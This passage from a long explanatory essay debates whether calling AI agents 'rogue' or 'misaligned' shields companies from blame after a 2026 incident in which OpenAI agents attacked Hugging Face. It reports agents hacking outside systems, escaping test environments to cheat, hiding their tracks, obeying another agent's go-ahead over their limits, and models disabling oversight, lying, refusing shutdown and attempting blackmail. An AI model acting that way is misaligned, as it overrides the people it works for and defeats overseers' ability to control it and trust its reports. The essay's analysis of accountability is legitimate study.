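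But copies of the model did not always act alike. Some read the message board, wrote that the attack was unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI describes an agent that had paused because it had no authority to harm real systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this instruction as authorization and continued.

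### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the best documented of several incidents. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) described another, in which researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over an abandoned German website and used it for weeks to communicate. The agents used anonymity tools to hide their tracks and may also have tried to impersonate the site's administrators. The letter calls this a "rogue operation" and, in the next sentence, a failure of OpenAI's safeguards and containment.

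In September OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had accessed outside databases, including ones belonging to the Australian and American governments. Higgins's first article was mainly about these cases, and his argument fits them better. According to the reporting he quotes, people had given the agents ordinary research tasks, and the agents resorted to hacking techniques when they struggled to collect data from websites. The reporting doesn't show that anyone had forbidden the agents to use those techniques.

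But Higgins has little direct evidence that the agents were free to hack. He infers that no guardrails were in place from a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a review of "our agents' use of internet access". He also suggests that OpenAI wanted to see whether its agents would hack, but his only evidence is that the company failed to prevent it. OpenAI's own wording does not settle the matter either. It announced that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services "when they shouldn't have", and that it had found 53 cases in which users' uploaded images were posted. "Shouldn't have" could mean that the agents had broken a rule, or only that OpenAI regretted the result.

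The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's statement that Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents got out of their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. If agents from several companies cheat in similar ways, the mistakes of OpenAI's on-call staff cannot be the whole explanation, and the companies' shared training methods become a more likely one. METR has asked the companies to investigate how training and the conditions of use produced the behaviour, and to let independent researchers conduct or at least review the investigations.

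## What do critics say the framing hides?

An investigation of the kind METR wants starts from what the agents did and works back to the causes. Nguyen and colleagues want regulators to start from the company. Their article of November 2026 is the fullest statement of the critics' case. They aimed it at people with legal powers, since by then a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorneys general of several states were looking into OpenAI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

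1. What an AI system does is the result of human decisions and processes. It does not reflect any intent, knowledge or agency of the machine's own.
2. Decision-makers at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, and its staff had several warnings and could have stopped the tests.
3. Words such as "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned" lead investigators to ask why the model behaved as it did.
4. That question makes the event look new and unforeseeable, which is how the company would like regulators to see it.
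5. The event was really a conventional failure of safeguards, and enforcers can hold companies accountable for those.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that investigators should start with the decisions and conduct of the companies that developed and deployed the system. Otherwise, investigators may end up producing the companies' defence for them.

Nguyen and colleagues claim more than their argument needs when they write that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". A bridge is also the result of human decisions, but when one collapses, engineers still examine the steel, and nobody supposes that the builders meant it to fall. Casey Newton, a technology columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, made a similar point in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. He accepted that talk of a model's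 values and intentions can absolve the people who built it. But he thought that AI companies could be responsible for their models and still not fully control them, and that the break-in demonstrated both. Somebody therefore has to describe the unexpected behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues could concede this and keep most of their case, because a company that does not fully control its product has more reason to watch it.

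The claim that OpenAI could have stopped the agents rests on better evidence. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning, on 26 May, to 29 July, when OpenAI found a last version of the model still running. The delay after 20 July is the hardest for the company to explain, because it confirmed that day that its models were responsible, so surprise cannot account for what followed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it did not shut down the research models until 23 July or stop training until 25 July.

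The early part of Nguyen and colleagues' timeline is weaker. It lists 1,200 agents under the security alert of 27 June, but that many gathered only on the later board, after 8 July. The staff who let the tests continue in June were therefore dealing with a smaller group. Nguyen and colleagues also quote OpenAI researchers who said at Black Hat, a security conference, that attackers would soon deploy "agent collectives". But the researchers were there to reconstruct the break-in, so their warning is weak evidence of what OpenAI foresaw beforehand.

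Asking why the model behaved as it did can help investigators show that OpenAI should have expected this kind of harm, because in this case the answer leads to training that rewarded some cheating and to signs of trouble in May. The danger that Nguyen and colleagues describe arises if the inquiry stops at the model, because the company can then say that something new happened and nobody could have foreseen it. The company can make that claim without using the word "rogue". Scientific American reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", while headlines called the agent "rogue".

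### Earlier and later versions of the complaint

People blamed computers long before computers could act as agents. *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, lists four barriers to holding people accountable for harm that involves computers. First, so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems responsible for it. Second, people treat bugs as inevitable. Third, people blame the computer, as when a clerk says the computer made the mistake. Fourth, software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal.

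Nobody thought the Therac-25 had a mind. Any machine too complicated for its users to see inside can be a scapegoat, so getting rid of the word "rogue" would not get rid of the excuse. People do not always blame the machine, either. Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, told Fortune (2026) of a "shell game" in which people ask whether the designer, deployer, business customer or end user is responsible, and everyone can answer that they don't know yet. She calls this "accountability laundering". It is closer to Nissenbaum's point about the number of people involved than to her point about scapegoats, because Crawford's list of who might be responsible does not include the AI.

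The critique took its present form in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a joint statement. Their well-known 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", had described language models as systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. In the statement, they said that the harms of AI follow from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it, and that the builders, not their systems, are accountable. They argued that fear of powerful digital minds distracted people from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking data.

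This complaint fits the pause letter poorly. Its signatories feared the machines, but they called on companies to stop training them, and so they too treated training as the companies' decision.

Salvaggio extends the parrot image to agents, which he calls a "stochastic flock". He concedes that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack Hugging Face. But he compares building such a system to building a pinball machine for words, whose designers have to know how the levers interact. He argues that a company that trains a model to find weaknesses in software should expect it to find them and prepare for that. Leaving these decisions out of the story produces what he calls "the system from nowhere". This argument is better than the claim that outputs simply result from human decisions, because it leaves room for surprise. Designers can't predict everything a system will do, but they can still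 put limits on it.

Two other writers extend this criticism to talk of catastrophe. In *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (Salon, 2026), Alex Galbraith asks whether companies that warn about the risks of their models should have to handle those risks themselves. In *The Other AIs* (The Contrarian, 2026), Houser calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink," Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that it never reaches a person. The more people discuss what the technology might decide to do, she writes, the less they discuss "what its makers are choosing to do with it right now."

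Houser compares OpenAI's conduct to a shooting and wants the company to explain why it aimed the weapon, turned off the safety lock and pulled the trigger. OpenAI did turn off safeguards, but nobody there targeted Hugging Face. Her metaphor makes possible negligence sound like a deliberate attack, so it exaggerates OpenAI's role about as badly as "rogue" downplays it.

### The decisions to train, release and race

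Critics say the framing hides companies' choices to train a model in a certain way, to release it, and to race against other companies. Documents record choices of each kind.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI then required a new form of monitoring for all its most capable models during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The new system should raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to the computing bill.

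So training with less monitoring had been a policy, and managers could change it within weeks. That doesn't show they had skipped monitoring to save the 20%. Pachocki described a misjudgement, and nothing public disproves this, though two other pieces of evidence might count against it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its way of training models could lead to such an incident. Nguyen and colleagues also find it "telling" that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The dismissals may have had other causes, and neither source reproduces a warning. If investigators find a written warning from before July, OpenAI will have trouble presenting the break-in as a surprise.

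The best-documented release decision concerns a different OpenAI model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, which includes "High" and "Critical" capability levels, to judge whether a model is too dangerous to develop or release. In *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI set out stronger safeguards for releasing it, and has since released it.

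Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Classifying a model also involves judgement. Newton reported in July that some safety experts thought the models behind the break-in had already shown Critical abilities, which should have halted further development under the framework. OpenAI did not answer his question about this, and it did not designate any model as Critical until Astra.

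Releasing Astra may still have been the right decision. Newton notes that Hugging Face had to defend itself with Chinese models because the American ones refused to help with much security work. A company could reasonably think that defenders need strong models soon. The critics argue only that someone weighed this and chose to release Astra, and that the public should be able to ask them why.

A company's choice is most easily mistaken for something inevitable when companies are racing each other. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.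 These are real constraints, though OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. The word "may" also means that a rival's carelessness would permit OpenAI to lower its requirements but would not force it to.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment from its original 2023 policy. As described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the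 whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Two details show how much choice Anthropic had. It writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of what rivals might do. Its explanation also varies with the audience. The policy uses the word "cannot", but Semafor cites an executive who told Time that it did not make sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", which is a judgement about whether a promise is worth making. Anthropic (2026) is more open in its announcement of the change than in the policy. It says it was "choosing" to restructure and lists other reasons, including an anti-regulatory political climate and tests too uncertain to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold.

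The companies point to competition in their defence, and it does limit what any one of them can achieve. A pause by the most careful company might leave the field to the others. The chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that one company cannot slow AI development without regulation. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead, or if all its main competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Under its policy since April, it would also "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

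But within months OpenAI did slow down on its own. In early August it delayed Astra, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Later that month it said that it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons. The pause was short and partial, and other companies kept working, so it is weak evidence about whether a company could stop for a year. But it does refute the idea that no company can slow down by itself. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included both views in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calling it "imperative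 to continue building smarter AI" and also writing that "we must make deliberate choices".

### Is talk of danger a form of advertising?

Some critics add that companies like to describe their models as dangerous because it makes the models sound powerful. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the autonomy story a "convenient framing". According to the institute's summary of an interview with her, she said it lets OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility while also presenting their models as extremely powerful". In her view, the company had neglected basic engineering. Houser thinks that awe attracts funding, and that a slowdown might give some companies more time to raise revenue before going public.

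A company can boast and excuse itself at once by saying its product was too clever for it to control. *Path to Astra* is probably the critics' best example, because it both announces that a model is dangerous and prepares customers for its release. But OpenAI's framework already required the company to assess the danger and add safeguards, and a company that released such a model without disclosing the danger would deserve far worse criticism.

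Newton called the theory that the break-in was a marketing stunt "ridiculous". OpenAI lost control of its models, the models attacked a partner company, OpenAI failed to notice for days, and law enforcement became involved. He found it more plausible that OpenAI might benefit afterwards by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but he doubted that any benefit could outweigh the risk of a model that attacks other companies.

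Other companies gained more visibly from the break-in than OpenAI did. Within days Nvidia, the chip maker, launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to promote open AI tools for security. Newton regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevent the "misaligned behaviors" that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Rivals can evidently use "misaligned" in marketing against the company whose model misbehaved, so every company has a reason to keep the word away from its own products. "Rogue" sounds worse, at least to customers deciding whether to let an agent into their systems, though investors who care mainly about raw ability may react differently.

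The most colourful language about the break-in came from outside OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of the rise and fall of "agent civilizations" and speculated about the frustration the agents "felt". Neither OpenAI's report nor the outside investigators' report uses the word "civilizations", according to The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026). VUB reported that Ann Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), argued that OpenAI had nevertheless encouraged this way of talking. She may be right about the effect, since OpenAI published passages of the agents' reasoning and called the break-in a "warning shot", and both make it easy for readers to picture an adversary. But publishing the reasoning also gave critics much of their evidence against the company.

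None of this establishes why anyone chose a particular word. Khlaaf and Houser show that the framing was convenient for OpenAI and infer that OpenAI adopted it for that reason. But Houser admits that the industry has plenty of "true believers" in catastrophe, and people who sincerely fear their own models would talk in much the same way as people exploiting that fear.

There is firmer evidence that AI companies coordinate their vocabulary about slowing AI development. Axios reported that all the leading companies had settled on "pacing", a milder term than "pausing" or "stopping", and had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI used the word in the title of its August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The announcement calls the break-in "the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and cites it as a sign of "growing risks associated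 with increasingly capable AI systems". That sentence avoids both "rogue" and "misaligned", but it still doesn't mention anyone who made a decision.

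## Is "misaligned" an accusation against the developer?

Some of the people who talk most about misaligned AI are also among the AI companies' harshest critics. Daniel Kokotajlo used to forecast the future of AI at OpenAI and now runs a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. On 30 September 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee about "rogue swarms" and "misaligned AIs". In the same testimony (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he said that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and that the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things made it likely to mistake a patch for a solution.

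Politicians also combine the two. The hearing had "Rogue AI" in its title, and its chairman, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, called AI agents "a product". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying of serious damage that "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". These speakers already wanted to hold companies to account, so they don't show how an ordinary reader understands the words, but they do show that a person can say "rogue" and blame the company without contradiction.

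Their argument has three steps. First, a system is misaligned only if it departs from what somebody meant it to do. The developer's job was to make it do that, so the developer failed. Second, researchers warned of this failure in print for years, so the developer should have expected it. Third, nobody forced the developer to run or sell a system with a fault that it knew about and could not fix.

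### Whose failure is it?

After researchers reported that some OpenAI models had refused to shut down and lied to testers, the consultancy Forrester objected to speculation that AI was escaping human control. Forrester's *Gone Rogue?* describes the behaviour as misalignment, "a predictable result of flawed training incentives and ambiguous instructions". In this usage, "rogue" refers to a choice by the machine, and "misaligned" to mistakes by the people who trained and instructed it. Forrester also says the models "acted exactly as they were trained to", which goes a little far, because trainers often don't know what they are teaching, as OpenAI discovered after the break-in.

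"Misaligned" implies that somebody failed but doesn't specify who. An essay in the magazine Noema discusses a drug company whose AI system deceives and coerces people, which neither the company nor the system's creators wanted. The essay calls the system misaligned with both, and treats the danger as one that the developer and the drug company accept by choosing to build and use such a system. The developer looks more at fault if the system ignored clear instructions, while the drug company looks more at fault if it gave the system careless instructions or too much access.

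Proposals from people worried about AI safety do not always hold the developer liable. The post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, on a forum popular with safety researchers, proposes that courts judge a model's act as if a private individual had committed it, then hold the company running the model liable, even under criminal law. If Google ran Kimi, which another company developed, Google would be liable for what Kimi did. That may be a sensible rule, since the operator controls access and can stop the model. But "misaligned" is mostly a criticism of how a model was trained, so the company held liable may not be the one the word accuses.

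The accusation is also limited, since people who make it accept that the developer did not want the harm. Similarly, people who say a car has defective brakes hold the manufacturer responsible without supposing that it wanted crashes.

### Years of warnings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 (Bourgon 2023, *Written statement* to the Senate), studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title makes the builder the subject, and they compare the companies' attempts at alignment to alchemy.

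Other writers had described behaviour much closer to what happened in July 2026. In the 2016 paper on accidents, the cleaning robot games its reward by switching off its own vision, much as OpenAI's agents tried to game their marker. Amodei, who co-wrote that paper and is now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the past few years in a June 2026 essay that "We could see clearly where the exponential was going". He meant the growth of AI's abilities and its effect on policy, not that he had foreseen a break-in, but a company that expects its models to become much more capable can expect their misbehaviour to matter more.

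Tests of real models had also shown warning signs. *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared*, an April 2026 op-ed in The Progressive, reports that in late 2024 OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its own oversight and then denied it to researchers. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts how Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about a company test in which Claude had attempted blackmail. Clark suggested that safety testing might reduce the danger, and Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better." *AI Safety Briefing*, a compilation of such findings, cites a British study from March 2026 that counted 698 cases of AI deception or covert action in real use, a fivefold rise in six months.

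The kind of harm matched these warnings quite well, although nobody predicted that agents would build a message board inside a service for installing software and use it to attack Hugging Face. A company could answer that the warnings were too general, but a man whose dog has bitten before can foresee another bite without knowing whom the dog will bite. What a court would require is a separate question. A better answer is that the same literature predicted a great deal that has not happened, including the end of humanity, and a company that guarded against every published warning would never release anything. That might excuse OpenAI for discounting a book, but it does little to excuse a company for discounting tests of its own models.

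The companies can't easily dismiss the gloomiest predictions as outsiders' fantasies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* turns such statements against the people who make them.

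But if a company's published warnings count against it later, it has a reason to test less or to keep quiet. Anthropic, for example, gave Congress the material for its questions by publishing the blackmail test. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German website but had "kept it under wraps". The officials' motive isn't known. Treating a failure to test or disclose as a fault in its own right would remove the incentive to avoid testing or keep quiet.

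### Going ahead anyway

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, so the claim that releasing a model is a choice must also cover running one inside the company. Before July, some OpenAI staff knew that agents had reached the internet, but the company did not know how much its training had encouraged them to cheat.

Astra is a clearer example of a release with a known weakness. Irwin's newsletter reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September, is much harder to monitor than earlier models, and that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". A model that is hard to monitor isn't necessarily misaligned, but if it were, the company would be less likely to notice. To its credit, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards for the launch, but it went ahead knowing that one of its main ways of detecting problems had become less reliable.

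The weakness is not unique to Astra. At the September hearing, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," he answered, as Liu reports. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English.

Sam Altman told an earlier Senate hearing that it would be "disastrous" for the industry if the law required developers to vet their systems before release. *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks in response whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems. The question is a little unfair, since Altman objected to a legal requirement and OpenAI does test its models. But without that requirement, a company decides for itself whether to vet its systems, which makes it harder for the company to say afterwards that the decision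 was not its own.

### Is "nobody knows how" an excuse?

Kokotajlo told senators that the science of aligning AI agents is "very new and underdeveloped", and more like psychology than engineering. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. Two months before the attack, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) listed as central unanswered questions whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail. Meanwhile, the models keep getting better at other tasks. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that Claude could make the code for training a small model run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026.

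All this can work as an excuse. A developer that used the best known methods could say that it did what anyone could, and that it deserves no more blame than a doctor who fails to cure an incurable disease. American law might partly support this defense. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), doubts that courts would currently impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness, which is hard while the industry is still working out what counts as careful practice.

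Unlike a doctor, who did not give the patient the disease, an AI company creates the system it cannot control, and it can choose not to build that system or to contain it better. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wants to apply an old legal rule for activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. A firm may blast tunnels with dynamite, but it must pay for any harm it causes, even if it took precautions. On this reading, "we can't make it fully safe" is the reason the company should pay. Krueger went further in Fortune, describing the companies' plan for superintelligence as rolling the dice. He argued that building systems that could go rogue and kill people is criminal endangerment, and that prosecution "should be on the table".

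Not fully understanding AI is also a poor reason for governments to delay regulating its developers. The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?* cites Representative Ted Lieu's comparison to the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug makers even though nobody fully understands how medicines work.

The second reading seems better wherever the company could have waited or contained the model, because a careful person who didn't know how to align a system would take that into account. But Porcaro admits that his case isn't a "slam-dunk", since courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for physical harm. AI also has more uses than dynamite, so making developers pay for all the harm it causes would probably discourage many uses that people want.

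The excuse is even weaker in OpenAI's case, because no unsolved scientific problem prevented the company from running its monitors on the hacking test or acting on what its staff had seen in May and June. Critics of the word are at least right that if people discuss the break-in only as an alignment failure, OpenAI can use the difficulty of alignment to excuse lapses that had nothing to do with it.

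### Blame and payment

A scientific failure and a reckless release do not deserve the same blame. In *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, the Substack writer chorrocks proposes grading blame as negligence, recklessness or intentional misconduct, according to what the people behind the system knew. On that scale, OpenAI's decision to resume the tests in July looks like negligence, because the warnings existed but no single group seems to have put them together. If a manager turned out to have understood them and gone ahead, that would be recklessness.

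*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) proposes a crime that separates a company's conduct from its AI's. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused serious harm and that the company had developed and deployed it, including for internal use. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. It would be liable for "its own failure to prevent" the harm, not for the AI's actions, so nobody would need to decide what the AI meant to do. Slabe also retells the story of Icarus, in which people usually focus on the boy who flew too high, to draw attention to his father Daedalus, who "chose the wax" for the wings.

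Slabe thinks a careful company should not be convicted, but he is sympathetic to making it pay for the harm its AI causes. He describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who compares building advanced AI to keeping wild animals. A tiger's owner must pay for the harm it does even if the cage was excellent, and this doesn't imply that he did anything wrong. A company could therefore owe the same compensation for an honest failure as for a reckless one, though the reckless one would deserve more condemnation.

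Hawley seems to want liability both with and without a test of fault, and he doesn't quite separate the two. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said at the hearing, which would make a company liable whether or not it was at fault. Yet the bill he announced the day before would make AI firms liable for "reckless" design and users liable for reckless deployment. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill, introduced with the Democrat Chris Murphy, covers both civil and criminal liability for hacking. Under a recklessness test, a company's admission that nobody knows how to align its models could count against it by showing that it knew about the risk, though the same admission might help it under a negligence test.

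Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a safety group, sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing, without waiting for a new law. The group is asking for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Does taking the danger seriously lead to regulation?

Critics of the framing often suspect that talk of dangerous AI helps the companies, but Futrelle (2026) argued the opposite in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation*. He compared the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one probably means there is an infestation. He was annoyed with progressives who dismissed the reports as hype. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with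 our lives". Sceptics called this a publicity stunt, and Futrelle pointed out that none of them had explained how attacking a company while leaving it could be marketing for it.

His article's subtitle, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively," gives his conclusion. He sees the danger as a reason to stop relying on the companies, and he complains that most of the remedies Amodei had just proposed would be voluntary. He also says that people who doubt that AI will take over still have reason to worry, because somebody could direct a similar swarm of agents at a water plant. *The Nation* had made a related complaint in 2024, in articles accusing the industry of claiming to support AI safety while trying to kill California's safety bill.

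Futrelle is right that fear and regulation go together easily, but they don't have to. Senators at the September hearing heard about the same agents and disagreed about what to do. The Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." A dangerous technology is a reason to hurry for someone who fears a rival's AI more than an American company's. The White House had just gotten AI executives to sign safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", which suggests that a government can acknowledge the danger and still leave the decisions to the companies.

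On the day Futrelle's article appeared, Lennard (2026) objected from the other side in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She argued that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI war machines while executives get rich. One government could regulate all of these things, but that reply is incomplete because "misaligned" does not describe the harms on her list.

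### Systems that do what the company wants

A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not the model inside it is aligned. A weapon that uses AI to hit the target its operator chose is aligned with its operator. Some harms come from systems that don't work well enough, and there too someone other than the developer may have made the important decision. A caption in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) blames overstated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it was ready.

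The word "misaligned" is hardest to apply when a product does the harmful thing it was designed to do. Character.AI offers chatbots that play characters and companions. According to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, plaintiffs in a wave of wrongful-death and product-liability suits accuse such platforms of dangerously flattering users and of fostering psychological dependency by design. Character.AI and Google settled several of the claims in early 2026, but the settlements do not establish whether the allegations were true.

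Suppose they were true. The company wanted people to keep talking to its chatbots, and people kept talking. The chatbots were therefore aligned under Google DeepMind's definition, which is based on the developer's intentions. Nobody at the company wanted a user to die, so one could call the deaths a result of misalignment, but that would be strange if the designers were aiming for the dependency that contributed to them. The designer in the 2016 paper, who picks the wrong objective, would correct it on seeing the result, whereas a company might keep such an objective because it makes money.

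Health insurance may be another example. Axios reports that patients have sued insurers, claiming that AI systems improperly denied care that doctors had recommended. If an insurer wanted its system to approve fewer claims, the system did what the insurer wanted.

One could stretch "misaligned" to cover these cases. The *International AI Safety Report* allows alignment to be measured against society's intentions, and Bengio wrote in 2023 that corporations can also be misaligned with what society wants from them. The chatbot would then be misaligned with its users' interests, and the company with the public's.

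But stretching the word removes much of what made it an accusation. The reply depended on a developer failing by its own standard, and this company met its own. Society's standard is also much harder to establish than a developer's. American lawmakers disagree, for instance, about what companies owe children. A Senate bill would require platforms to take reasonable care when designing features that increase minors' engagement, while the House passed a bill that left such language out. "Misaligned" also makes a profitable decision sound like an engineering error. "Exploitative" or "deceptive" would describe the company's conduct more clearly and directly.

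In its narrow sense, "misaligned" describes an AI that doesn't do what its developer intended. The word then applies when a company tried to build something safe and failed, but not when a company set out to make its users dependent and succeeded. Someone who used only this word to identify blameworthy companies would miss the second one.

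## If an AI system is an agent, are people less responsible?

Much of the dispute over "rogue" and "misaligned" depends on a rarely stated assumption that there is a fixed amount of blame for every harm, so blaming the AI more means blaming its makers less. People who believe this and want to hold a company responsible have a motive to deny that its AI can act at all, while a company that believes it has a motive to emphasize the AI's independence. If the assumption is false, people can describe an AI system as an agent without excusing anyone.

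### Is blame a fixed quantity?

Philosophers who reject the assumption that responsibility is a fixed amount, to be divided among everyone involved, call it the "pie fallacy". Suppose Ann and Ben, who have never met, each slip a fatal dose of poison into the same man's tea, and he drinks it and dies. Ann would have been fully responsible for his death had she acted alone, and she still is, because she did the same thing for the same reasons, with a dose that was enough to kill him. The same is true of Ben. If responsibility were a fixed amount, Ben's dose would cut Ann's share to a half, and eight more poisoners would cut it to a tenth, even though her own conduct would be the same.

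Philosophers disagree more about a case in which Ann and Ben each put in half a fatal dose. Some say that Ann is less responsible because she only contributed to the death, and others say that she is as responsible as before. Even if she is less responsible, Ben's guilt is not the reason, because she would have contributed just as much if the other half had come from a contaminated kettle. Her responsibility depends on what she contributed, what she controlled and what she could have foreseen.

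An employer and an employee can also both be fully responsible, though for different things. Suppose a haulage firm gives a lorry to a driver it knows has two convictions for drunk driving and never checks on him, and he kills a cyclist while drunk. He deserves all the blame for choosing to drink and drive. His choice doesn't make the firm any less careless, because it should have checked on him precisely because he might choose badly.

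Compensation does work like a pie, because the cyclist's family can recover its losses only once. If the family has lost £1 million and the driver pays £300,000, the firm owes at most £700,000. Dividing payments may encourage people to divide blame too, though only experiments can show how they assign it.

Somebody else's action can still reduce a person's responsibility. Suppose a camper leaves a fire smouldering in dry woods. It goes out, but a stranger relights it and the forest burns down. The camper was careless, but she is much less responsible than if her own fire had spread. This is because her fire had stopped being a danger, not because there is someone else to blame, and the same would be true if lightning had relit the wood. An AI agent's harmful act might reduce its developer's responsibility in the same way, but only if the developer's own mistakes would otherwise have caused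 no harm.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic argument that machines which learn will do harm for which nobody can fairly take the blame. It runs like this:

1. People are fairly responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through the operating manual, which tells the user what to expect. If a candle burns down a house in the normal way, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is.
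3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither its maker nor its user can predict everything it will do.
4. Neither of them therefore controls the machine well enough to be fairly responsible for all of its actions.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs.

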